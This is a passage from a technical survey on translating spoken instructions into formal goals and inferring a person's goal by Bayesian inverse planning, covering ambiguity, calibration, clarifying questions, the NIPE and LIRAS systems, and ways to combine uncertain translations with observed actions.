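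AmP's main finding therefore still holds for these models, though in a weaker form. They sometimes give several readings, but without special training they usually miss at least one reading in database questions. These tests don't cover the strongest models of 2026, which may do better.

Drawing more samples helps little when the translator assigns a much higher probability to one reading than to the other. If the other reading has a probability of 1%, ten samples have less than a 10% chance of including it.

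A grammar can supply readings that the translator misses. Clark and Katz run each sentence through the English Resource Grammar, a large set of rules that linguists wrote by hand. The grammar produces separate analyses for different attachments, and another program lists the possible scopes. Fixed rules then turn each result into a logical formula. The system accepts a language model's translation if it is equivalent to one of these formulas, rejects it if a complete search finds no match, and otherwise leaves it undecided.

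On 3,000 translations of long sentences by three small language models, the system's verdicts agreed with the reference labels 99.7% of the time. In all ten disagreements, the system accepted a translation that was labeled incorrect. Five of these translations used a legitimate alternative scope. In the other five, the sentence had the form "some A is not B" and the system accepted "no A is B". The grammar permits that reading but doesn't indicate that people would rarely intend it.

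The system also covers only a limited part of English, and its conversion rules must be adapted for each domain. A grammar can't determine which red key the person wants or how many forks are missing, because the sentence doesn't contain that information.

### Calibration

If an assistant is to use the translator's probabilities, they should match how often its translations are right. A translator is calibrated if, of all the translations it gives a confidence of 0.8, about 80% are correct. Expected calibration error (ECE) measures the departure from this. Researchers sort the translations into groups, or bins, with similar confidence, and compare each bin's average confidence with its accuracy:

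ECE = 100 × Σ (n_b / n) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

Here n_b is the number of translations in bin b, and n is the total. Suppose 60 of 100 translations have a confidence of 0.9, and 48 of those are correct. The other 40 have a confidence of 0.5, and 20 are correct. The first bin is off by 0.1 and the second is exact, so the ECE is 6%.

In *Calibrated Interpretation*, Stengel-Eskin and Van Durme (2022) measured the calibration of language models that translate requests into programs. They used two datasets of requests to a digital assistant, such as booking a flight, and two of database questions. Most models trained on assistant requests were fairly well calibrated, but the same kinds of model were overconfident on database questions. For instance, one small model had a token-level expected calibration error (ECE) of 1.27 on an assistant dataset and 7.64 on a database dataset.

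The much smaller size of the database datasets was not the main reason, because the error rose only to 2.40 when the researchers cut the assistant training data to the same size. As the wording became less familiar, the models' confidence fell along with accuracy on the assistant requests but rose on the database questions.

For goal inference, the confidence of the whole translation matters more than that of each token. Stengel-Eskin and Van Durme compared two ways of calculating it, the average token probability and the minimum. For BART-large, the average gave an expected calibration error (ECE) of 16.85 and the minimum gave 6.23. The average does badly because one doubtful token barely lowers it when the other tokens are easy. If 19 tokens have a probability of 0.99 and one has 0.3, the average is 0.96, even though the doubtful token could determine which block goes on top.

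Ambiguity complicates these measurements, because a dataset usually contains only one reference translation per request. One database question asked for "the number of different series names and contents". BART-large wrote a query that counted the names and listed the contents, which is a valid reading. The reference counted both, so the answer was marked wrong. Equivalent queries with different text were also marked wrong. When the researchers instead compared the queries' results, one of the overconfident models turned out to be better calibrated, though still overconfident.

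A translator can be perfectly calibrated on average without recognising ambiguity. Suppose 80 of 100 instructions are clear and the other 20 each have two equally likely readings. A translator that always gets the clear ones right and picks one reading of the others will be correct 90 times on average. If it always reports a confidence of 0.9, its ECE is about zero, but its confidence doesn't help the assistant tell the clear instructions from the ambiguous ones. To show that a translator reflects ambiguity, researchers need several people's interpretations of the same instruction, as in the AmP annotation.

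### Grouping equivalent translations

Samples can also look more varied than they are, because a formal language allows many ways to write the same goal. Suppose an assistant draws ten translations of "put the red block on the blue block on the table":

| Translation | Samples |
|---|---|
| `(on-table red)` | 4 |
| `(on red blue)` | 3 |
| `(and (on red blue))` | 2 |
| `(and (on red blue) (not (on-table red)))` | 1 |

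The probability of a meaning is the sum of the probabilities of all the translations that express it. If the assistant counts each text separately, putting the red block on the table is the most common translation. But the other three translations are equivalent to each other, since a block resting on another can't also be resting on the table. When the assistant groups the samples by meaning, stacking the blocks is more common, by six to four.

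Rewriting translations in a standard form is the way to group them that takes the least computation. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues put the parts of each formula in alphabetical order and replaced its variable names with neutral ones, so that formulas differing only in those respects became identical. This method misses some equivalences. Clark and Katz use a solver, a program that searches for a situation in which one formula is true and the other false. If no such situation exists, the formulas are equivalent. For the last goal in the table, the solver would also need the rule that a block can't be in two places. Planetarium's equivalence test builds in this kind of knowledge.

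Another method is to compare what the translations do. In *Disambiguate First, Parse Later*, two readings count as duplicates if their queries return the same result. This can merge translations that mean different things. For example, any two queries that return nothing will match, which is why some tests run each query on several databases. Two planning goals can likewise have the same best plan in one room and different best plans in another. If key 1 is the nearest red key, the same plan is best for both "have key 1" and "have any red key". But if key 1 is stuck, only the second goal can be achieved with another red key.

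### When to ask a clarifying question

If the samples still disagree after grouping, the instruction may be ambiguous or the translator may be unreliable. Asking the speaker to clarify helps with ambiguity, but not much if the translator mishandles the answer too.

Ziletti and D'Ambrosi (2026), in *Disentangling Ambiguity from Instability in Large Language Models*, distinguish ambiguity in a question from instability in a model's answers by having a model write out the possible readings of the question and then answer each reading several times. For example, "How many patients over 18 have atopic dermatitis?" could refer to age now or age at diagnosis. If the readings differ but the answers to each one are consistent, the system should ask the user. If the answers to a single reading vary, the system should send the question for human review, and if the readings also differ, it should ask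 the user as well.

To measure instability, they take the similarities between all the answers and subtract the part that the readings account for:

S = W_RR − W_RI (W_II + εI)⁻¹ W_IR

W_RR holds the similarities between answers, and W_II holds the similarities between readings. W_RI and W_IR record which answer came from which reading, I is the identity matrix, and ε is a tiny number that lets the inverse be computed. The instability score is high when the similarities left in S show that the answers still vary.

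The instability score was tested on five models, including Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, using two sets of 300 general-knowledge questions with known readings. When a question the model failed was paired with one it didn't, the score rated the failed question less stable 63% of the time on one set and 64% on the other. Guessing would get 50%, and a score based on the overall variety of answers got 55% and 57%. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the instability score was close to guessing on both sets. The distinction is useful for deciding how to respond, but the score is a weak predictor of errors.

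A simpler policy is to act only when the translator's confidence is above a threshold. *Confidence Modeling for Neural Semantic Parsing* (2018) showed that this raises accuracy but lowers coverage. In *Did You Mean...?*, Stengel-Eskin and Van Durme (2023) compared a threshold with asking the user. They used 100 requests to a digital assistant for which the translator's confidence was below 0.6, so errors were much more common than usual. To ask, the system turned its translation back into English, and people judged whether this paraphrase matched the request.

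| Policy | Programs run | Correct | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run everything | 100 | 33 | 67 |
| Run only if confidence is at least 0.40 | 32 | 16 | 16 |
| Run if the user accepts the paraphrase | 68 | 31 | 37 |
| Translate the accepted paraphrase again and run that | 68 | 40 | 28 |

The threshold blocked 76% of the wrong programs, but also about half of the correct ones. Asking for confirmation recovered nearly all of those correct programs but led to more errors. Retranslating the accepted paraphrase worked better, probably because the paraphrases were more regular than the original requests.

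People accepted many wrong translations because the paraphrase often hid the mistake. The same could easily happen with the red keys. If the translation is `(has person key1)` and the assistant asks, "Do you want the red key?", a person who needs `key2`, which is also red, will say yes. The assistant has to ask about what distinguishes the likely translations, such as "Do you want the red key by the window or the one by the stairs?"

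Offering a list of options doesn't help if people can't see how the options differ. Stengel-Eskin and Van Durme also had people choose from paraphrases of the translator's top outputs. In the 93 cases where they picked one, their choices corrected five wrong translations and replaced four correct ones with wrong ones. Many of the options looked like rewordings of each other but stood for slightly different programs. The trained model in *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests* explains each option more explicitly, and its stated reading matched its query in 91.7% of human judgements on Ambrosia. That makes a list more promising, although the judges were checking explanations, not choosing what they themselves had meant.

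An assistant that can watch the person has another reason not to rely on translation confidence alone when deciding whether to ask a question. Two readings of an instruction may call for the same next action. If both red keys are in the same locked room, for example, the assistant has to open the door whichever key the person meant. It can do that first and postpone the question, and the person's next few steps may make asking unnecessary.

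## Computing the probability of each goal from a translation

To infer a person's goal from their actions, an assistant needs a map, the rules of the world and a record of what the person has done. If these come as ordinary sentences, a language model can translate them into a formal language, and a planner and Bayes' rule can then be used to compute the probability of each goal. NIPE, which Ying and colleagues built in 2023, does this for written descriptions. LIRAS (Language-Informed Rational Agent Synthesis), a 2025 successor from an overlapping team, does it for descriptions combined with images. In both systems, the words come from someone describing the scene rather than from the person whose goal is being inferred.

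### From a description to a posterior in NIPE

In NIPE's scenarios, Alice is on a game show obstacle course with a gold, a silver and a bronze trophy. In most scenarios, she needs keys to reach some of the trophies. The text describes the course, the rules and what Alice has done so far, and the task is to infer which trophy she wants. NIPE follows an approach called rational meaning construction, in which sentences become parts of a probabilistic program, as in the tug-of-war example. GPT-3.5 translates three kinds of sentence.

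The language model translates sentences about the layout into conditions on a map. For example, "The bronze trophy is behind a red door" doesn't give the door's location, so the translation only requires a red door in front of the trophy. A separate program, rather than the language model, then generates a grid map that meets all the conditions.

Sentences about the rules become PDDL actions. If a key opens only doors of its own colour, the unlocking action has this precondition:

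`(exists (?c - color) (and (iscolor ?k ?c) (iscolor ?d ?c)))`

This line requires the key k and the door d to share some colour c. In another version of the game, a key opens only doors of a different colour, which a translator can express by negating the line. Ying and colleagues wanted to see whether the translator could infer the second rule from examples of the first. They let it rewrite only the unlocking action in the domain.

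Sentences about Alice become evidence. "Alice walks 3 steps east" translates into three moves. "Alice picks up a red key" leaves out her route and which red key she took, so its translation is a subgoal that she has reached:

`(exists (?k - key) (and (has Alice ?k) (iscolor ?k red)))`

Each prompt contained two or three example translations, and NIPE used rejection sampling to discard invalid code. NIPE did not use the language model after that. It computed plan costs with A* search, then used the Boltzmann model and Bayes' rule to convert them into a posterior over the goals. It could calculate this posterior exactly because there were only three goals.

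### Alice's four steps south

In the scenario from the first section, the gold trophy is 2 steps east of Alice, the silver is 3 steps south and the bronze is 5 steps south. She walks 4 steps south. The earlier calculation left out picking up a trophy. The calculation here includes it and assumes that every move and pick-up costs 1, β is 1, and a player may take only one trophy.

Gold then costs 3 (two moves and a pick-up), silver costs 4 and bronze costs 6. NIPE's prior is proportional to 1/cost, so the prior probabilities of gold, silver and bronze are in the ratio 1/3 : 1/4 : 1/6, or 4:3:2. The table shows the probability of each southward step for each goal.

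| Goal | Prior | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Whole walk | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gold | 0.44 | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.00002 | 0.0001 |
| Silver | 0.33 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.09 | 0.032 | 0.16 |
| Bronze | 0.22 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.256 | 0.84 |

The fourth step separates silver from bronze. Alice is standing at the silver trophy, and if she wants it, she can finish at a cost of 1 by picking it up. Any move would take her away from it and bring the cost to 3. The probability that she goes south anyway is:

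e⁻³ / (e⁻¹ + 4e⁻³) = 0.09

If she wants bronze, going south costs 3 in total and each of the other moves costs 5, so the probability is still 0.71. She wouldn't pick up the silver trophy, because that would end her chance of getting bronze.

After three steps, the posterior probability is 0.60 for silver and 0.40 for bronze. The fourth step raises bronze to 0.84. Ying and colleagues gave this scenario to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and asked for ratings directly. Unlike people and NIPE, both models rated silver highest, which had been the most probable goal before the fourth step.

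The probability of bronze depends on the modelling choices. It is 0.67 with β = 0.5 and 0.97 with β = 2. The list of alternative actions matters about as much, since the probability is only 0.63 when the list leaves out the pick-up action.

On a grid, the PDDL domain lists the handful of alternative moves, but in everyday life there is no such list. *Inverse planning of social interactions in relationships* (2026) points out that standard tests of inverse planning skip the step of identifying alternatives, and uses a language model to generate the alternative actions an observer might have in mind. The language model then influences the denominator of the Boltzmann formula as well as the description of the world.

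### NIPE compared with people and with language models

Ying and colleagues wrote 18 scenarios in four versions of the game. In one version, any key opened any door. In another, the key had to match the door's colour, and in a third, it had to be a different colour. The fourth had no doors but gave exact distances. They recruited 46 participants, who rated each trophy from 1 ("definitely not this trophy") to 7 ("definitely this trophy"). They excluded six participants who had disagreed with the majority on most of their scenarios. Each scenario received 14 to 16 sets of ratings.

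The researchers gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 the same instructions as the participants and asked for ratings on the same scale. They averaged at least 20 answers per scenario from each model, then calculated how strongly each system's answers correlated with the average human ratings.

| System | Correlation with people | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| NIPE | 0.927 | 0.877 to 0.953 |
| GPT-4 answering directly | 0.658 | 0.403 to 0.79 |
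| GPT-3.5 answering directly | 0.100 | −0.145 to 0.361 |

NIPE's translator was a version of GPT-3.5, which was nearly useless at inferring Alice's goals on its own but could translate the scenarios well enough for a planner to infer those goals.

GPT-4 did well on the first two versions of the game. Its correlation was only moderate when the scenario gave distances, and near zero when keys had to be a different color from the doors they opened. In one of those scenarios, the gold and silver trophies were behind a yellow door, the bronze trophy was behind a red one, and Alice picked up a yellow key. Although the text included the rule that yellow keys don't open yellow doors, GPT-4 rated gold and silver 6 and bronze 1, and explained that the yellow key would open the yellow door. Once the rule is part of a PDDL precondition, the planner always applies it.

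The comparison is less favourable to translation than the table suggests, because the researchers used a simple prompt that didn't ask the models to reason first. They acknowledge that other prompts might have produced better answers. Both models are also more than three years old.

### Adding images and a model of the agent in LIRAS

NIPE's designers decided in advance what kind of agent Alice was: someone who sees the whole course and wants exactly one trophy. In *Language-Informed Synthesis of Rational Agent Models* (Ying, Truong and colleagues, 2025), the language model makes those decisions too. Their system, LIRAS, takes a written description, a question and a series of video frames, and works in four stages:

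1. The translator, Gemini 2.0 Flash, writes a PDDL domain from the description, and LIRAS redraws it until the code is valid.
2. The same model writes a configuration file for the agent. The file lists the possible goals, says whether the agent can see everything, and gives the possible costs of each action. It also sets the rationality parameter, which is 1 by default.
3. The model looks at each frame one grid cell at a time and writes PDDL facts about what is there. LIRAS works out the agent's actions by comparing successive frames.
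4. An inference program lists every combination of goal, belief, reward and cost, and updates the probability of each one after every action.

In one example from the prompts, a person wants one of three balls, which are in boxes, and can't see which ball is in which box. The configuration lists three goals and three sets of walking costs. If there are three boxes and the person believes the balls are in one particular arrangement, there are six possible beliefs, so the program tracks 3 × 3 × 6 = 54 combinations. For each combination, it calculates which actions would look efficient to someone with that belief. To get the probability of a goal, it adds up the probabilities of the combinations that include it.

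The researchers tested LIRAS on 235 scenarios. In the food truck scenarios, a student who can't see every truck walks around a campus, and the observer infers what the student believes and which food they prefer. In the astronaut scenarios, the observer infers how hard each kind of terrain is to cross and how much the astronaut values the packages along the way. The rest use the grid of doors, keys and gems, in four versions with different rules for the keys and a fifth with two players. For the grid scenarios, the researchers recruited 100 participants and excluded 13 who rated every option as likely. For the food truck and astronaut scenarios, they used published averages.

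The table gives each system's correlation with human judgements. In the "translation only" column, Gemini 2.0 Flash had the full translation it had written for LIRAS, but answered the question itself instead of passing the translation to the inference program.

| Task | Gemini 2.0 Flash | GPT-4o | o3 | Translation only | LIRAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food trucks: beliefs | 0.01 | −0.03 | 0.52 | 0.03 | 0.80 |
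| Food trucks: preferences | 0.23 | 0.15 | 0.45 | 0.19 | 0.75 |
| Astronaut: value of packages | 0.11 | −0.20 | 0.33 | 0.20 | 0.87 |
| Astronaut: terrain costs | 0.02 | −0.17 | 0.80 | −0.08 | 0.75 |
| One key opens one door | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.73 | 0.57 | 0.79 |
| Two keys open one door | 0.19 | 0.39 | 0.73 | 0.42 | 0.74 |
| Keys are reusable | 0.21 | 0.29 | 0.52 | 0.45 | 0.75 |
| Key must differ from door | 0.12 | 0.11 | 0.79 | −0.11 | 0.74 |
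| Two players | 0.11 | 0.36 | 0.81 | 0.53 | 0.78 |

The "translation only" column is the most direct evidence that the inference program matters, since it uses the same language model and formal description as LIRAS. Averaged over the nine rows, the correlation falls from 0.77 to 0.24 when Gemini does the inference itself. Gemini without the translation averages 0.17. The translation raised Gemini's correlation from 0.11 to 0.53 with two players, but it didn't help with the food trucks, and Gemini did worse with it where keys had to differ from doors. Ying and colleagues are therefore a little too harsh in concluding that Gemini is no better with the translation than without it.

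OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model, is a much stronger competitor. It scored slightly higher than LIRAS on terrain costs, keys that must differ from doors, and two players, but the confidence intervals overlap so widely that these tasks are effectively ties. LIRAS's lead is clear in the first three rows, where the intervals don't overlap. In two of those rows, the observer has to allow for a student who can't see every truck, and in the third, the observer has to separate the value of a package from the difficulty of the terrain. Without an explicit list of combinations, a model can easily find one explanation for a detour and miss the others.

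On the five grid tasks, LIRAS's inferences matched people's ratings about as closely as people's ratings matched each other. When the researchers split the participants into two groups, the correlations between the groups' average ratings ranged from 0.73 to 0.80.

Two scenarios show how a change in wording should affect the posterior. The player makes the same movements in both, walking up and then turning right towards a blue key and gem B, and only one sentence of the instructions differs. If each key works only once, participants and LIRAS rate B the most likely goal, because a player who wanted one of the other gems would have fetched the nearer blue keys on the left. If keys are reusable, the single key on the right is enough to open both blue doors in front of gem A, so participants and LIRAS rate A and B about equally likely. GPT-4o, by contrast, gave B a probability of 0.80 and A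 only 0.05 when keys were reusable.

### One translation per scenario

Both systems used a single valid translation for each scenario. In pilot tests, NIPE's results varied little between samples, which its developers attribute partly to the small number of maps that fit a given description. LIRAS's developers found that translations that ran successfully hardly differed in meaning, since the instructions specified the rules fully. They had also added the grid size and a list of the agent's possible actions to the instructions.

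These are reasonable grounds for stopping at one sample in these tests. But the samples would also vary little if the translator made the same mistake with a rule every time, and the validity checks wouldn't catch it. The high correlations are better evidence that most of the translations were right, because a planner with the wrong key rule would often produce results that differ from people's judgments.

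NIPE's posterior is exact only for one set of rules and one map. It doesn't include uncertainty about the translation from words to code, a step that Ying and colleagues note isn't Bayesian. With instructions as ambiguous as "get me the red key", a single sampled translation would hide the ambiguity.

Wong, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Open-World Cognition as On-Demand Synthesis of Probabilistic Models*, draw more samples but still end up with one program. Their system writes probabilistic programs for stories about sporting events, in which any detail, such as an injury or the weather, may matter. At each stage, a language model writes and scores several candidates, and only the best goes on to the next stage. The system's answers matched people's better than those of the same language model answering directly, with or without written reasoning. Picking the best candidate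 should reduce errors, but it leaves out the other readings, as drawing a single sample does.

### Agreement with people and accuracy about goals

The correlations for NIPE and LIRAS measure how closely the systems' answers resemble people's, not how often the systems infer the true goal. LIRAS's developers chose this measure on the grounds that questions about the probability of someone's mental state have no correct answer to compare with. That suits a theory of how people reason about each other, but an assistant is helping someone who does have a goal, and it can infer the wrong one.

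People and an inverse planner can also make the same mistake, because both assume that Alice walks efficiently. If she was distracted and walked past the silver trophy by accident, both would favour bronze, and their answers would still be highly correlated.

A high correlation doesn't show that the probabilities are the right size, either. If a second system moved each of NIPE's probabilities halfway towards one third, it would give bronze 0.59 instead of 0.84 in Alice's scenario, but its correlation with people's judgments would be the same. The difference matters when an assistant has to decide whether to act or ask a question, because the estimated chance of being wrong rises from 16% to 41%.

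Gusmão, Oren and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Shot Goal Recognition with Large Language Models*, tested whether newer models could identify the true goal. They gave each model a planning problem already written in PDDL, a list of candidate goals and some of the actions from a plan for one of those goals. The model had to give each goal a probability, and its answer counted as correct if the true goal had the highest probability, including ties. The test resembles LIRAS's "translation only" version, but with a translation that is guaranteed to be correct.

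For comparison, the researchers ran a program based on landmarks, which are actions that every plan for a goal must include. It picks the goal with the largest share of its landmarks among the observed actions. Each problem had 14 or 15 candidate goals on average.

| System | Correct, 10% of actions seen | Correct, 50% seen | Correct, all seen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landmark program | 44.8% | 69.0% | 98.8% |
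| GPT-OSS 20B | 67.3% | 76.7% | 96.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 47.3% | 45.5% | 78.5% |
| GPT-4o | 44.3% | 36.4% | 44.8% |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 3.0% | 6.8% | 24.5% |

GPT-OSS leads in the first column partly because it puts more goals in first place, an average of 4.9 compared with 1.3 for the landmark program. When the researchers divided the credit for each correct answer by the number of goals in first place, the landmark program scored 39.4% and GPT-OSS scored 27.6%.

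In the last column, the models have the whole plan, so they only have to apply the actions in order and check which goal holds at the end. A simple simulator can do this without error, but GPT-5.4 missed the goal in about a fifth of the problems. In one problem, it derived the wrong final stack of ten blocks. GPT-4o did no better with the whole plan than with a tenth of it, so it was hardly using the actions as evidence.

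These results probably understate what GPT-5.4 can do. The models had to give the probabilities before explaining them, and GPT-5.4 produced only about 1,100 tokens per problem when it saw all the actions. GPT-OSS, a much smaller model, produced about 7,800, which suggests that it reasoned much more before answering. The prompt also included no warning that actions might be missing, and some models treated the gaps as contradictions. Gusmão and colleagues leave open whether asking for the reasoning first would help.

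The strongest current models can plan better than those NIPE was compared with. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, 2025) reports a test on 360 newly created planning tasks, in which Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245, the best conventional planner solved 234, and GPT-3.5 solved none. Planning forwards isn't the same as inferring goals, but the improvement in planning removes one reason to expect direct answers to fail. NIPE's lead over GPT-4 is therefore weak evidence about how it would compare with a current model.

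### Goal inference in real time

An assistant has to update its inferences while the person is still acting, which limits how long a model can reason. *MindZero* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash with extended reasoning turned off so that they could respond quickly. The models watched a simulated person, inferred the goal at every step and guided a helper. The study measured how much sooner the person finished.

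In a grid world where the person wanted to bring two coloured blocks together, neither model saved any time. Their inferred goals kept changing, so the helper kept changing direction and never picked anything up. In a simulated household, GPT-5.2 saved 9.4% of the time needed and Gemini 3 Flash saved 17.7%. The researchers excluded two slower systems from the real-time tests, both of which track several hypotheses with repeated calls to a language model.

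Their own method uses inverse planning to train a model instead of running it each time. A small model watches some actions and writes down several possible goals, g₁, g₂ and so on, with probabilities q₁, q₂ and so on. Its reward is:

R = Σ qᵢ log(P(a | gᵢ) P(gᵢ)) − Σ qᵢ log qᵢ

In the grid world, a planner supplies P(a | gᵢ), and in the household, a language model estimates it. For a given list of goals, the reward is highest when the probabilities equal the Bayesian posterior. In Alice's scenario, the reward is −2.70 for the posterior (0.84 for bronze and 0.16 for silver), −2.87 for complete certainty about bronze, and −3.02 for an even split between the two. The reward therefore trains the model towards the answer that explicit inference would give, without labels for the true goals.

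Trained this way, models with 4 and 8 billion parameters saved 23.0% and 24.5% in the grid world. The best household result was 19.1%, from a 4-billion-parameter model. Training the model to give only its best guess lowered that figure to 10.3%, and removing the second term of the reward, which penalises overconfidence, lowered it to 5.2%. Both drops support keeping a distribution over goals.

The researchers also had 12 people each carry out four household tasks with different helpers. The trained model saved 19.7% and Gemini 3 Flash saved 23.4%, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. So for ordinary household goals, a current model answering directly can already be useful without a formal translation or a planner. The planner's likelihoods made a larger difference in the grid world, where guessing from common sense doesn't help.

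## How wrong and ambiguous translations change the goal probabilities

NIPE and LIRAS each used one translation per scenario, so any mistake in it directly affected the goal probabilities. The example of the two red keys from the first section is small enough that we can calculate by hand how much error a mistake causes, and how much of that error an assistant can correct by keeping more than one translation.

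The person wants gem B, which needs key 2, and says, "get me the red key." Based on their movements alone, B has a probability of 0.8, and A and C have 0.1 each. Suppose the translator gives probability 0.8 to `(has person key1)` and 0.2 to `(has person key2)`, so its most probable translation is wrong.

### Three ways to combine translations with actions

A translation z bears on the goal through P(z | g), the probability that a person with goal g would want what z describes. For key 1, this is 1 if the goal is A, 0 if it is B and 0.5 if it is C. For key 2, the values are 0, 1 and 0.5. If the assistant knew that z was the right translation, Bayes' rule would give:

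P(g | z, a) ∝ P(g) × P(a | g) × P(z | g)

The priors are equal, so they cancel. With key 1, the products are 0.1 for A, 0 for B and 0.05 for C, so the posterior is 0.67 for A and 0.33 for C. With key 2, the products are 0 for A, 0.8 for B and 0.05 for C, so the posterior is 0.94 for B and 0.06 for C.

The simplest policy is to keep only the most probable translation, ẑ:

P(g | u, a) = P(g | ẑ, a)

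Here ẑ is key 1, so B gets a probability of 0. No later action can raise it, because each action only multiplies B's probability by some number, and the product is always zero. Even if the person walked straight to key 2, the assistant would still divide all the probability between A and C.

An assistant can also compute the posterior for each translation and average the results, using the translator's weights:

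P(g | u, a) = Σ q(z | u) × P(g | z, a)

The sum runs over the translations. B gets 0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × 0.94 = 0.19.

The third policy treats the translator's weights as likelihoods, meaning measures of how strongly the words support each translation, and applies Bayes' rule once to the words and actions together:

P(g | u, a) ∝ P(g) × P(a | g) × Σ q(z | u) × P(z | g)

The sum is 0.8 for A, 0.2 for B and 0.5 for C. Multiplying these sums by the probabilities of the movements gives 0.08, 0.16 and 0.05, so B has a probability of 0.55 after normalization.

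The last column of this table shows B's probability after the person takes a few more steps that are five times as probable under B as under A or C.

| Policy | A | B | C | B after more steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the top translation | 0.67 | 0 | 0.33 | 0 |
| Average with fixed weights | 0.53 | 0.19 | 0.28 | 0.20 |
| Let actions reweigh the translations | 0.28 | 0.55 | 0.17 | 0.86 |

The two policies that keep both translations give different answers because the average never asks which translation fits the person's behaviour. The movements have a probability of 0.1 if the person wants key 1 and 0.57 if they want key 2. Bayes' rule therefore raises the weight of key 2 from 0.2 to 0.59:

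new weight of z ∝ q(z | u) × P(a | z)

Averaging the two posteriors with these new weights gives 0.59 × 0.94 = 0.55, the same as before. The averaging formula is correct when each translation is weighted by its probability given both the words and the actions. The fixed-weight version uses the probability given the words alone, so the probability of B can never rise above 0.2, however clearly the person heads for key 2.

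Fixed weights are right in one case, when the translator's prompt already describes the person's movements. The weights may then reflect those movements, and reweighing would count the same evidence twice. The example is also simplified in that, before the person speaks, they are equally likely to need either key. When that isn't so, the assistant also has to correct for the translator's own prior.

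These differences affect whether the assistant asks before fetching a key. In the earlier example, a wrong key wastes 20 steps and a question takes 1. An assistant that keeps only the top translation calculates no risk in fetching key 1, which suits both A and C, so it fetches the wrong key without asking. Under fixed weights, fetching key 1 wastes 3.8 steps on average. Under reweighing, key 2 is the better choice, but fetching it wastes 5.5 steps on average. Both averages exceed the 1 step a question takes, so an assistant using either method would ask.

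Domke (2025), in *Large Language Bayes*, draws the same contrast for statistical models. A language model writes many probabilistic programs from a plain-language description of a problem, and each program makes a prediction from the data. A "flat" average weights each prediction by the probability the language model assigns to its program. The full method also multiplies this weight by the probability the program assigns to the data.

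In one test, a user had recorded whether it rained on each of 22 days and wanted a forecast for the next day. Of 1,024 programs written by Llama 3.3 70B, 960 ran. Many treated the days as independent and predicted rain with a probability near 0.36, the share of rainy days. Others predicted about 0.67, the share of days when the weather matched the day before. Averaging the predictions with equal weights gave 0.573. Reweighing them gave 0.793, because one program that tracked patterns over several days received most of the weight. Domke found reweighing clearly better on a problem with 150 measurements of gold in a rod, but not obviously better on polling or city temperatures.

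An assistant that samples translations must not apply the translator's weights twice. *Large Language Bayes Is Not Reparameterisation-Invariant* (2026) explains that when programs are sampled from a language model, the model's probabilities cancel, so each sample should be weighted only by the probability of the data. Suppose eight of ten samples are key 1 and two are key 2. Weighting each sample by the probability of the movements gives key 2 its correct total of 0.59. Also multiplying by the translator's weights of 0.8 and 0.2 would lower that total to 0.26.

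Reweighing also can't raise the probability of a translation that is missing from the samples. Domke shows that the number of samples needed grows with the gap between the weights before and after seeing the data. If the right translation starts with a weight of 0.01 and the actions should raise it to 0.9, his bound implies about 81 times as many samples as when the actions leave the weights unchanged.

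### When every candidate is wrong

Reweighing favours the candidate that fits best, even if none fits well. Suppose there are two candidates, both wrong translations, and the first gives each of a person's steps a probability of 0.5 while the second gives each step 0.4. If they started out equally probable, the first is 87 times as probable as the second after 20 steps, which puts them at about 0.99 and 0.01. The assistant looks certain of the first translation, but it has only established that this translation fits the steps better than the other.

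In *Stacking-Based Weighting for Large Language Bayes in M-Open Settings*, Bhide, Gupta and colleagues (2026) observed this concentration on three problems about losses from natural disasters. They had a language model write 250 programs for each problem and didn't assume that any of them was right. After reweighing, the top program for each problem had a weight of 1.000 for hurricanes, 1.000 for floods and 0.998 for wildfires.

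Their alternative, stacking, hides one observation at a time and chooses the weights that best predict the hidden ones, with a penalty for moving far from the original weights. For floods, it gave two programs weights of 0.59 and 0.41. For hurricanes, it gave a weight of 0.76 to a different program from the one reweighing had picked. Both methods predicted new data about equally well, so the evidence for stacking is that it avoids unwarranted certainty without losing accuracy. Bhide and colleagues don't claim that its weights measure the true uncertainty. An assistant would also struggle to use stacking early on, because a person's first few steps provide few observations to hide and predict.

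### Allowing for an error rate

Many systems return just one translation. An assistant can still avoid giving B a probability of zero by assuming that the translation is wrong with some probability ε (epsilon). With two keys, the support that the words give to each goal becomes:

(1 − ε) × P(ẑ | g) + ε × (1 − P(ẑ | g))

If the assistant gives key 1 a probability of 0.9 and the other key 0.1, this comes to 0.9 for A, 0.1 for B and 0.5 for C. Multiplying by the likelihoods of the movements gives 0.09, 0.08 and 0.05, so B's probability is 0.36 after normalizing. The next table shows how the result depends on ε, again with further steps that favour B by five to one.

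| Assumed error rate | B now | B after more steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.21 |
| 0.05 | 0.22 | 0.58 |
| 0.10 | 0.36 | 0.74 |
| 0.20 | 0.55 | 0.86 |

The lower the error rate ε, the more contrary evidence the assistant needs before it overrules the translation. B becomes more probable than A once the actions favour B by more than (1 − ε)/ε to 1, which is 9 to 1 at ε = 0.1 and 99 to 1 at ε = 0.01. The movements in the example favour B by 8 to 1, so A remains slightly more probable at ε = 0.1.

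Allowing for translation errors lowers the true goal's probability only slightly when the translation is right. Suppose the person had wanted A, and their movements had favoured A by 8 to 1 over both B and C. The probability of A would be 0.94 with full trust in key 1 and 0.92 with an error rate of 0.1. This loss of 0.02 is small compared with the gain of 0.36 for the true goal when the translation is wrong.

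A designer can estimate ε by checking translations of similar requests. For instance, Balyo and colleagues tested six translators on goals written by people and found error rates of 4% to 8%. The designer can use the translator's own confidence instead only if it is well calibrated.

When the assistant can't list the other possible translations, it can add one candidate that stands for "none of these". Under that candidate, the words provide no information, so the goals keep their prior probabilities. If this candidate has a weight of 0.1 and key 1 has a weight of 0.9, the probability of B is 0.22. This is lower than 0.36 because the probability set aside for errors is now spread across all three gems, whereas before most of it went to B.

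### Errors about the world

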